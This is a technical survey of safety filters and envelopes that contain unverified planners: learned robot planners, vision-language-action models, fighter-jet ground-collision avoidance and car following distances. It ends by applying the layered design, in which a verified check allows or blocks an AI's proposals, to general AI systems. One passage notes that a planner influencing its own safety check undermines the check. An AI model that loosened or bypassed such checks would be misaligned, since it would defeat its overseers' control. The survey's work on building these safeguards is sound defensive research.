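For any planner within its limits, a margin of 19.2 centimetres is enough on 95% of runs in similar weather. Retraining the planner does not change the wind, so this estimate remains valid as long as the cart operates in the same places. An estimate of the learned model's error is less likely to remain valid, because a new planner can take the cart into states where that error is larger than anywhere in the calibration data.

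## Experiments in simulation and on robots

Slowing the cart's planner from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s shrinks the margin from 18 centimetres to 6, so only the slower planner can use a passage 20 centimetres wider than the cart. Researchers have tested several ways to make a planner slow down only near obstacles, which could let it use such passages and still move quickly elsewhere.

### Several planners with different top speeds

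Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the robot a set of planners, each with its own speed limit and precomputed margin. Later papers call the method Meta-FaSTrack. The software grows a tree of waypoints from the robot's position and first tries to connect each new waypoint with the fastest planner, which has the largest margin. If the obstacles, enlarged by that margin, block the connection, it tries the next slower planner.

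Speeding up needs no extra care, because the fast planner's error bound contains the slow planner's. Slowing down is harder. The slow planner's bound contains no speeds above 0.35 m/s, so a cart moving at 0.5 m/s is outside it at any position. The cart therefore needs room to slow down before the slow stretch begins. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call this room the *switching safety bound*.

For some machines, the switching bound is larger than either margin. Suppose a car drives at constant speed around a point, in the tightest circle its steering allows. To get closer to the point, it must first leave the circle and turn around outside it. A computer finds the switching bound by working backwards from the slow planner's bound, collecting every state from which the machine can reach that bound despite the worst planning and wind. It stops when the region formed by these states covers the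 fast planner's bound. The position part of this region is the switching bound. This bound may be too large, because the region includes manoeuvres that begin outside the fast planner's bound. For the cart, the switching bound equals the fast planner's margin, so slowing down takes no extra space.

The software often detects that a narrow passage requires a slow planner only after a fast one has reached the waypoint before it. The software then goes back one stretch and checks whether the robot could slow down there without leaving the switching bound or hitting anything. If so, it adds a slower version of that stretch to the tree. Otherwise, it drops the new waypoint or goes back further.

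Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the method with a six-variable quadrotor model that splits into three two-variable problems. The whole precomputation took 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The quadrotor may tilt by up to 0.15 radians, which gives a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 m/s². Its sideways margin in still air, by the cart's formula, would be 17 centimetres at 0.5 m/s and 4 centimetres at 0.25 m/s.

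They then flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, while a motion-capture system measured its position and orientation about 235 times a second. In the flight they plot, the quadrotor stayed well within its margin, even when the planner changed. They do not report the number of flights. The motion capture came close to the perfect sensing the proof requires, but the proof does not strictly cover these flights because the six-variable model lets the tilt change instantly, which no real quadrotor can do. Tilting delay accounted for most of the ten-variable quadrotor's margin. In these flights, the unused margin may have absorbed the delay.

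### A separate margin for each straight segment

Many planners produce paths made of straight segments, and a machine can follow a straight segment closely once settled onto it. *PA-FaSTrack* (planner-aware FaSTrack; Sahraeekhanghah, 2022) uses this to give each segment its own bound.

Suppose a machine can accelerate at 2 m/s² along each axis and follows a plan at 0.5 m/s in still air. If the plan turns by 90 degrees, the machine overshoots by about 6 centimetres along the old direction and falls behind by the same amount along the new one. If the plan turns by 10 degrees, the sideways error is only about 2 millimetres. FaSTrack's single bound must allow for the sharpest possible turn at every moment.

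The planner-aware method computes one value function $V$ for a straight segment at constant speed. On segment $i$, the relative state lies in a set $\mathcal P_i$ that contains every $r$ with $V(r)\le\rho_i$. When the plan turns by an angle $\Delta\theta$, the same states appear rotated by $-\Delta\theta$ as seen from the new segment. The next bound is the smallest level set that contains the rotated set:

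$$\rho_{i+1}=\max\{\,V(r) : r\in \text{Rot}_{-\Delta\theta}(\mathcal P_i)\,\}.$$

The bound therefore jumps at sharp corners and hardly changes at gentle ones. It also tends to grow along the plan, because the software can't measure in advance how far the machine will have strayed by each corner. Whenever the planner replans, the software restarts the sequence from the actual relative state.

In simulations of a five-variable car model and a four-variable double integrator, the new bounds were sometimes more than 3 metres smaller than FaSTrack's. The car drove through a gap that would have been too narrow with FaSTrack's margin. A learned planner could use the method only if software first converted the planner's output into straight segments at constant speed.

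Replanning rules also affect how much warning the machine gets. When the simulated car detected a new obstacle, it checked the current segment and the next one. The double integrator checked only the current segment, so it could be late to detect that the obstacle blocked the next one.

### A speed limit that depends on the nearest obstacle

The Parametric FaSTrack method of Jeong and colleagues can use any speed limit in a range, rather than a few fixed speeds, because its neural network supplies a bound on the gap between the car and the planning point for each limit. At every step, the software measures the distance $D$ from the car to the nearest obstacle and picks the highest speed limit whose bound fits inside a circle of radius $D/2$. The planning point is then at most $D/2$ from the car and so at least $D/2$ from the obstacle. The car cannot hit the obstacle as long as the gap stays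 below $D/2$. If no bound fits, the software uses the lowest speed and relies on obstacles enlarged by that speed's margin.

When the car has to slow down, the gap between it and the planning point may exceed the new bound. The software then moves the planning point to a random position near the car and outside the enlarged obstacles, and plans again. The printed algorithm compares only positions in this step, but as the cart shows, a machine can be moving too fast for the slow bound at any position. The method has no counterpart to the switching safety bound, so its safety argument is incomplete even for an exact network. Lowering the limit in small steps reduces the problem.

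Jeong and colleagues compared four planners on identical obstacle maps, with 20 simulated runs each. The unguarded planner was model predictive path integral control, which simulates many random control sequences and favours the ones that score well.

| Planner | Average time to goal | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| FaSTrack | 37.3 s | 0 of 20 |
| Meta-FaSTrack | 30.1 s | 0 of 20 |
| Parametric FaSTrack | 22.5 s | 0 of 20 |
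| Unguarded sampling planner | 10.9 s | 7 of 20 |

Adapting the speed removed 40% of FaSTrack's travel time, but the parametric version still took about twice as long as the unguarded planner. The margin does not account for all of that difference. The unguarded planner uses the car's own equations and has no separate limit on planning speed, and its average presumably covers only the 13 runs that reached the goal. The benchmark has no planner with a modest guessed margin, which many engineers would use. Such a planner might have avoided most of the seven collisions while adding little travel time.

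Twenty runs are enough to show that the unguarded planner is more dangerous, since chance alone would rarely produce a split of seven collisions to zero. They give only a rough upper limit on the guarded planners' collision rates. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still complete 20 runs without a collision about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence.

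This matters more for the parametric version than for FaSTrack, because Jeong and colleagues did not prove the learned bound and leave formal probabilistic guarantees for the network to future work. They also trained a network for the ten-variable quadrotor with three adjustable speed limits, which took 14 hours. In a simulated flight, the vehicle slowed near obstacles and sped up again in the open.

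### Reinforcement learning with a safeguard or a simpler model

A planner that learns by trial and error produces its worst plans at the start of training, so the safety layer has to work from the beginning. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) checks a learning agent's trajectories against precomputed reachable sets during both training and use. The tests included only stationary obstacles.

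*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes reachable sets from recorded data instead of a model of the robot. The agent starts with random behaviour and a stored safe plan, and the safety layer adjusts unsafe proposals from the first step. The safety argument doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, but it requires data that capture how the robot can behave.

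Another approach is to train the planner on a simplified model of the machine and rely on a good tracking controller afterwards. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) describes a planner trained this way for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. During training, the quadrotor took on any commanded tilt instantly. In the test, a separate controller had to rotate it towards the commanded angle. The task was to fly to a point 9 metres along without crossing the 9-metre line, so the goal lay on the safety limit.

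Rabiei and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the full quadrotor stays safe for a whole run:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed on the simplified machine, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the motion. The initial tilt error is $e_0$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the controller corrects errors and how much each new command adds. $D$ is the total change in the commanded tilt over the run. With $\delta=0.025$, no initial error, $L=\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, each radian of commanded change lowers the guarantee by two percentage points, so it reaches zero after about 49 radians. A planner that switches between 0.25 radians left and right at every 0.05-second step would reach that total in about 5 seconds. FaSTrack's margin covers such a planner for unlimited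 time.

One experiment varied the controller's stiffness and damping, with 100 starting states for each setting. Failures occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second and a damping ratio of at most 0.6). This supports the idea that good tracking preserves safety, but 100 runs without a failure at a given setting are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, slightly more than the allowed 2.5%.

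The test also did not meet two conditions of the theorem. The theorem requires that a small change in tilt cause only a small change in the probability distribution of the next state. Random noise can ensure this, but the simulation's printed equations contain none. Without noise, even slightly different tilts can lead with certainty to different states, and the distance between those distributions is the maximum possible. The theorem also limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to 0.025. The training instead limited a discounted average per step, which would permit about five unsafe steps in a 200-step run. The planner may well have learned to be safer, but the experiment does not test the stated guarantee.

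No safety layer intervened during these flights, and the limit had no added margin. The reward included a bonus for coming within 10 centimetres of the goal, so a margin based on a tracking error bound of 5 centimetres would have kept the plan away from the limit and still left part of the bonus region reachable.

### Planners that generate whole trajectories

Flow-matching planners start from a random sequence of states and actions. A trained network moves the sequence, in many small steps, towards the kind of trajectory found in its training data. Diffusion planners work similarly. Neither guarantees that the resulting trajectory avoids obstacles or that a machine could follow it.

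*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) corrects the plan during the later steps of generating it. A small optimisation finds the smallest change that moves the plan out of the obstacles, brings its actions within their limits and makes successive states agree with the equations of motion. The optimisation uses the barrier inequality from safety filters, but applies it to the plan being generated instead of a moving machine. The correction gets stronger towards the end so that the finished plan satisfies the constraints.

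A simulated maze contained two obstacles that were absent from the training data. The plain flow planner's worst intrusion into forbidden space averaged 0.37 in the benchmark's units, and the corrected planner's was zero. The correction also raised the average reward from 1.43 to 1.69. In two simulated walking tasks, where a height limit conflicted with fast jumping, the correction lowered the reward by 9% for a one-legged robot (from 1.02 to 0.93) and by 17% for a two-legged one (from 1.07 to 0.89).

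The planner did worse when software only generated several plans and discarded the bad ones. The average intrusion in the maze was still 0.16, because a network that had never seen the new obstacles rarely produced a plan that avoided them. Any check that can only reject plans has the same problem when a planner meets unfamiliar constraints.

The guarantee requires the optimisation to have a solution at every step, which Huang and colleagues report for all their experiments. It also needs a model of the machine, and when they learned the one-legged robot's model from only 0.1% of the data, intrusions averaging 0.07 reappeared. The guarantee covers only the planned motion. The plans still deviated slightly from the equations of motion, and wind would add to the error, so a real machine would also need a bound on tracking error.

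### Learned robot arms near people

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, added a filter to diffusion planners that control a real robot arm. The arm sorted blocks while a person reached for others on the same table. It also took blocks from a moving hand and brought a forkful of food into a mouth, which in the measured tests was a hole in a printed face. They also used SmolVLA, a small network that follows written instructions, for the task of taking blocks from the hand.

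These planners output a short sequence of actions at a time. The filter turns the sequence into a smooth path, and the arm may only slow down or stop along that path. The software checks a thousand times a second whether the arm could continue briefly and then stop without endangering anyone. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping maneuver that passed.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
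|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79% | 80% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 0% | 80% |
| Time spent in violation | 56% | 0% |

The averages cover four combinations of planner and task, with 30 runs each. With 120 runs in each group, random variation could still hide a drop in completion of up to about nine percentage points. The braking filter differed more clearly from a barrier-function filter, which pushed the arm away from the person. On the sorting task, the arm completed 24 of 30 runs with the braking filter and 13 of 30 with the barrier-function filter. Pushing often moved the arm into positions that the planner had not encountered in training and could not recover from.

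The software works out every place the hand could reach, given limits on its speed and acceleration, and does the same for the arm. It counts a "violation" if the two regions overlap while the arm has more energy than the task allows, whether or not the arm hits anyone. For sorting, the arm must be standing still when the regions overlap. The filter enforces this same condition, so a count of zero shows that it applied its rule in time on real hardware, but is weak evidence that the limits on the hand's motion were right. Römer and colleagues also assume a bound on the arm's tracking error without deriving one. The methods in the earlier sections compute this bound.

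In simulation, the planner had a 91% completion rate across three benchmark tasks with its original controller. The filter needs joint commands, and converting the planner's output into joint motions lowered the rate by 21 percentage points, to 70%, before any braking. Turning braking on changed the rate only slightly, to 69% or 72% depending on the type of safety limit. The planners on the real arm already produced joint commands, so they avoided the loss from conversion.

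*RAIL* (2024) also combines a diffusion planner with reachable sets. In its real-world test, an arm moved an object past wine glasses and stacked blocks. The arm completed the task safely with the safety filter, but without it the planner broke the safety rules, even though all 75 of its training demonstrations were safe. Each filtered plan took about 0.42 seconds to compute. That is fast enough for stationary glasses but too slow for a hand moving at 1 m/s, which would travel 42 centimetres in that time. Römer and colleagues write that the method handles only stationary constraints and noticeably reduces task performance.

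### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models are almost entirely unverified. Researchers test filters for them on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles added near the objects or along the robot's path.

*VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function filter to the π0.5 model. The share of collision-free runs rose from 18.7% to 77.9% when the model controlled only the gripper's position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it also controlled the gripper's orientation. The filter fits an ellipsoid around the obstacle most likely to cause trouble and protects only the gripper.

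Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They build the barrier function $h$ from a map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f,\qquad f<0,\qquad h=0\ \text{on every obstacle surface},$$

which makes $h$ positive and smooth throughout the free space. The filter applies the barrier inequality at hundreds of points on the arm and enlarges the obstacles to cover the surface between them. A single map with 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds to process. A coarse map of the whole workspace combined with a fine one around the task took 8.5 milliseconds, so the envelope can follow moving obstacles.

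They ran 400 simulated episodes for each of four groups of tasks. Each cell gives the result without the filter and then with it.

| Tasks | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 79% → 10% | 58% → 72% | 19% → 67% |
| Varied goal | 72% → 13% | 50% → 58% | 20% → 53% |
| Varied object | 73% → 6% | 50% → 39% | 21% → 38% |
| Several steps in a row | 83% → 6% | 40% → 53% | 13% → 50% |
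| All | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | 18% → 52% |

The filter often helped the model finish, because a collision can end the attempt. It lowered completion when the model reached for an object that the filter treated as an obstacle. The arm then kept trying without reaching the object, much like the Segway at the closed gap. In the same test, Wilkinson and colleagues' version of the *VLSA* filter completed 68% of tasks and had collisions in 27% of episodes. The two filters completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, so the wider protection prevented two thirds of the remaining collisions but also lost some completions that had involved a collision.

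According to the theory, a filter that covers the whole arm should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the remaining ones to broken assumptions. The sensors did not detect some obstacles. Some objects slipped in the gripper, so the protected points no longer matched their position. The simulator's contact shapes can also extend beyond the visible objects. The proof requires the arm to move at the commanded velocity, but the arm no longer did so when it touched one of these invisible edges. When the filter left out the held object, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 9% to 23%.

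They also ran the filter on a real arm. The model had learned to put a banana into a bowl from 430 demonstrations without obstacles. Without the filter, the arm hit several objects on a cluttered table. With it, the arm completed the task without touching them. In a longer trial with the filter, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. These were demonstrations, and the number of attempts was not reported. The setup used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to monitor the table, which is more sensing than most robots have.

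Other results suggest that perception is now the main weakness. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters to enforce constraints that users describe in words. These filters reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on two tasks when the filters had to find the obstacles in camera images instead of receiving their positions. In *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026), violations fell from 9.9% to 1.1% on a cube task, but only from 26.1% to 15.4% on a pushing task.

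A filter for manipulation also needs to identify which object the arm may touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) gets this from the model's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image it is using. This is fast enough to follow moving obstacles, but it lets the unverified planner influence its own check. If the model attends to the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object. This conflicts with the no-bypass assumption of Wan and colleagues, under which nothing the planner outputs may loosen the check. Wilkinson and colleagues use a separate object detector to clear the target from the map. The detector can also make mistakes, but they do not come from the planner.

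### Rare failures take more runs, or worse planners

Experiments of this size measure typical behaviour well. A few dozen runs are enough to show that a margin doubles the travel time or that a quadrotor normally uses only part of its bound, as in the simulations of Chen and colleagues. They say little about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, an engineer needs this many runs without a single failure:

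| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million |

Even if all 1,600 of Wilkinson and colleagues' filtered episodes had been free of collisions, they would have shown only that the collision rate was below about 0.2% for those tasks. A single failure, however, can refute a model, as when Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot left its limits after 4,000 successful simulations.

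Counting how often the filter intervenes would make each run more informative, because interventions are much more common than crashes. Kim and colleagues report this count for their corridor robot, but Römer and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues don't report it for theirs. Showing that a filter fails in fewer than one in 1,000 interventions takes 2,995 interventions without a failure. If a competent planner triggers one intervention in every ten runs, the test takes about 30,000 runs. With an untrained planner that triggers ten per run, it takes only about 300. But an untrained planner may not reproduce the situations in which a competent one triggers interventions, so engineers would need to test with several different bad planners.

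## Safety envelopes in aircraft and cars in service

US Air Force fighters have carried an automatic safety filter since 2014, which gives it a far longer record than any robot experiment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot acts as the planner, makes unverified decisions and may be disoriented or unconscious when the system acts.

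### One escape manoeuvre, simulated continuously

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. The software uses the inertial navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the nearby terrain. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

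Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery were about to begin. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) divides this path into three parts: a short delay in which the aircraft continues as before, the roll and pull-up, and a straight climb. The terrain profile conservatively keeps only the highest point at each distance. Model predictive shielding, described earlier, also simulates an escape at each check. Auto GCAS can rely on a single escape because the ground does not move and a fighter can nearly always avoid it by climbing.

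Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Burns, whose team worked on Auto GCAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

### A margin set by what pilots would accept

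Auto GCAS's designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This ranking puts the pilot's freedom to fly the mission ahead of preventing every crash, whereas the proofs in the earlier sections hold safety fixed and allow whatever performance is left.

This makes sense for a filter that its users can turn off. If a system prevented every crash while it was on, but pilots switched it off on one flight in ten, it would prevent only about 90% of crashes, assuming crashes were equally likely on all flights. The Auto GCAS designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident seen in the past, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

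To find out what pilots would tolerate, engineers had them fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own comfort limit and rate their anxiety at that moment. Niedober and colleagues report that the results fit well with the rule that an automatic recovery is acceptable if it starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is a time and not a height. For an aircraft with its wings level, flying at constant speed $V$ in a dive at angle $\gamma$, a pull-up at $n$ times gravity loses a height of

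$$H=\frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

At 650 knots and 5 g, ignoring the roll and any delay, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Extra height for 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 11 m | 44 m |
| 30° | 380 m | 250 m |
| 55° | 1,160 m | 410 m |

A fixed buffer of 410 metres would suit the steepest dive but trigger constantly in low-level flight, while one of 44 metres would leave less than a fifth of a second in the steepest dive.

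The 1.5 seconds then became the error budget for the whole design, covering errors in the terrain map, the navigation and the predicted recovery. FaSTrack instead starts from the errors and computes the margin they require. Like the aircraft design, Bohn and colleagues' method fixes the margin first, but it then limits the planner, which was not an option with fighter pilots.

The engineers verified the system by simulation and flight test instead of computing an invariant set. They simulated every test run before flying it, and began with at least 4 seconds to spare before working down to 1.5. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports a total of more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. As with the robot-arm trials, even a perfect record of that size would only show that the failure rate was below about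 0.2%, and only for dives like those tested.

The pilot can also override the system, which violates the no-bypass assumption of Wan and colleagues. Testers at first wanted an override that always worked, but flight tests changed their minds, as Skoog explains in a passage reproduced by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. In hard pull-ups, an override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more height. A disoriented pilot is likely to make this mistake. The operational system still has an override, so its protection depends partly on the pilot, the planner it is meant to contain.

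### Twelve F-16s saved, by the manufacturer's count

On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

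Before the system entered service, its developers expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, according to a report carried by DefenceTalk. It has already saved close to 14 aircraft and more than 10 people, according to the manufacturer.

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) describes one clear case, in which a student lost consciousness at 17,000 feet. The jet entered a dive of about 55 degrees, and the instructor was calling for a recovery for the third time when the system pulled the jet up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed and angle, it would have hit ground at sea level in about 10 seconds.

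Deciding whether the software saved an aircraft can require judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help. The F-22 version uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot. Lockheed Martin lacked the data to analyse these events as it does for F-16s.

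Counting a save means estimating what would have happened without the system, and no comparable fleet flies without it under the same conditions. The count also comes from organisations that developed or operate the system, and it includes only successes. A better measure would be the rate of ground collisions per flight hour before installation, compared with the rate afterwards in aircraft with the system switched on.

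The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* states that F-16 deaths from flying an intact aircraft into the ground have fallen to zero since Auto GCAS was installed. However, an F-16 pilot died this way in Michigan in December 2020. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to spatial disorientation at night and in cloud, with degraded satellite navigation as a contributing factor. The crash contradicts the claim only if the jet had a working Auto GCAS, and it may not have, since Popular Science later put the share of F-16s with the system at about two thirds.

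It does point to a way the system could fail to prevent a crash. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position on the map, and under the do-no-harm rule it may act only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. If the navigation data become doubtful, the system may not be allowed to act. The same fault can also distract the pilot, as it did in Michigan, so the pilot may lose the system's protection while distracted and more likely to need it.

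Published figures on unwanted activations are mostly anecdotal. A test-squadron pilot told Jaros that the squadron had seen three in 1,000 flight hours, and one more during a strafing run towards rising ground. Three events are compatible with a true rate of 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 hours. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the base's test engineers had adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers since 2010 to reduce such activations.

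The filter could also change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who liked the two arrows on the display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The researchers warn that pilots could use these arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Past accidents would then be a poor guide to the system's benefit, much as calibration runs are after engineers retrain a planner.

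The record is still good evidence that a filter can contain an unverified planner, including one that has stopped working. But the hazard is narrow. Engineers mapped the terrain beforehand, the aircraft has plenty of spare power, and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere.

### More protection and many more false alarms in light aircraft

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) measures both sides of the trade-off for a version that NASA developed with small aircraft in mind. This version can climb straight ahead or while turning left or right, and it waits to act until only one of these escapes still works.

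In more than 60,000 simulated situations with a Cessna 172, the system prevented 98.45% of crashes. Many failures occurred near stalling speed in steep mountains. The rate was lowest in left-turning climbs, at 96.61%, and the system also predicted the aircraft's path least accurately in left turns. The researchers had tuned the prediction to the simulated aircraft, so the system might work less well on a real Cessna with an unusual load or a worn engine.

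To measure false alarms, they replayed more than 8,000 real flights. The system would have intervened unnecessarily in 34% of them, mostly near airports. NASA's software suppresses activations in rectangles around runways, and the researchers tested this on one month of data, covering 2,318 flight segments and nearly 930 hours:

| | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |
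| Segments with no activation | 40% | 66% |

Even with suppression, that is about two activations per flight hour, several hundred times the rate the F-16 pilot reported. Few pilots would leave on a system that activated that often. The comparison with the F-16 is rough because the Cessna flights included many practice landings, and the researchers had to reconstruct bank angles from position data without allowing for wind.

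Suppression also removes protection inside the rectangles. Shrinking the margin elsewhere may reduce protection less, because most activations in the crash simulations left a comfortable gap above the terrain.

### From human pilots to learned controllers

Aviation engineers call this kind of design *runtime assurance*. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies the Simplex architecture to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a high standard, but not the complex function.

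In NASA's light-aircraft system, the pilot takes the place of the complex function. Several monitors can check for different hazards, but none can directly take control of the aircraft. A separate component chooses between them, which prevents two safety systems from trying to control it at the same time. This component is designed to protect people first, then property, then the mission.

The same structure can be used with a learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Feron, 2021) introduces safety filters for complex control systems of this kind. Hobbs worked on automatic collision avoidance at the Air Force Research Laboratory and later worked on ways to certify learning controllers for aircraft and spacecraft.

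Learned controllers have flown the X-62, a modified F-16 used for research. In 2023, DARPA, the US defence research agency, flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. In 2026, Lockheed Martin used new AI agents on the X-62 to intercept another aircraft. Integrating the agents and testing them on the ground took three months, according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026).

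Such flights are mainly evidence about the agents, because a flight without an intervention does not test the recovery function. Auto GCAS has a stronger record as a filter because human pilots have repeatedly triggered it.

Regulators are moving towards runtime assurance but do not yet have a complete certification regime for learned components. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, review guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a process standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing. In their reading, all three place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, give it hard limits and keep a human supervising.

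Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company whose product follows this pattern, and they say in their abstract that the guidance "requires" it. They are more careful in the main text, where they note that the sources include concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes AI that engineers freeze before use from AI that continues to learn in service. A runtime monitor could in principle bound both, but only frozen AI stays the same as the version engineers tested.

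The FAA is cautious in its own use of AI. In September 2026 it put into service an airspace management system that uses AI, but air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### A following distance for automated cars

On the road, a safety envelope also has to allow for what other drivers do. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS gives the car's planning software, which may be learned, a minimum distance to keep from other vehicles and prescribes a response when the distance becomes too short.

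Suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as it reasonably could. The car behind takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may still be accelerating during that time. It then brakes to a stop. The distance that just avoids a collision is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{u^2}{2B}\right]_+.$$

Here $v$ and $u$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, $b$ is the minimum braking it applies afterwards, and $B$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

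Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, $a=2$ m/s², $b=4$ m/s² and $B=8$ m/s². These are illustrative values. The formula gives

$$30+1+128-56.25=102.75\ \text{m},$$

or a gap of 3.4 seconds. Drivers are commonly taught to leave 2 seconds, which would be 60 metres.

The proof is by induction, as for black-box Simplex. If the distance is safe now and the car always makes the prescribed response when the distance becomes unsafe, the car cannot run into the one ahead. This holds for any driving software, but only if the assumptions about both cars are right. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops instantly, the last term becomes zero and the required distance rises to 159 metres. RSS excludes such extreme cases because a car that allowed for all of them would be of little use in traffic.

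The choice of braking values strongly affects how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and follows at exactly the minimum distance at 30 m/s, one lane carries:

| Guaranteed braking of the rear car | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 103 m | 1,000 |
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 1,660 |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,470 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour today. With guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², driving more slowly raises the flow only a little, to a peak of about 1,300 cars an hour at around 36 km/h.

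Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. If one does so 50 metres ahead at the same speed, the distance becomes too short, and the prescribed response is to brake at 4 m/s² or more. This is firm braking, whereas human drivers often just ease off the accelerator in this situation. Gentler braking would be more comfortable, but the proof would not cover it.

Guaranteeing harder braking avoids most of this, but the car must then be able to brake that hard. Suppose the software assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² and keeps a distance of 39 metres, but worn tyres limit the car to 5 m/s². If the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 77 metres, almost twice the distance the software keeps.

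## Applying the design to general AI systems

Several research groups want to contain general AI systems with the same layered design, in which an unverified AI proposes actions and a verified check allows or blocks them. The proof behind a car's following distance uses a few measurable quantities: two speeds, a gap, a response time and three limits on acceleration and braking. An AI that answers questions or manages servers has no such list, so these groups first have to define the quantities and limits that a proof would rely on.

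### Six ingredients in three settings

The proofs need a state that the check can observe, dynamics that predict how the state changes, limits on the planner's commands, a bound on disturbances, a definition of harm and a fallback controller. The table lists what each of these would be for a language model that directs a warehouse robot, an agent that changes cloud infrastructure (the rented servers, databases and network rules behind an online service) and an assistant that talks to a person.

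| | Robot | Cloud agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed, obstacles | Configuration, stored data, traffic | The conversation and the person's beliefs, health and surroundings |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | Documented effects of each command, behaviour of running software | How the person reacts |
| Command limits | Speed cap | List of permitted operations | Almost any text |
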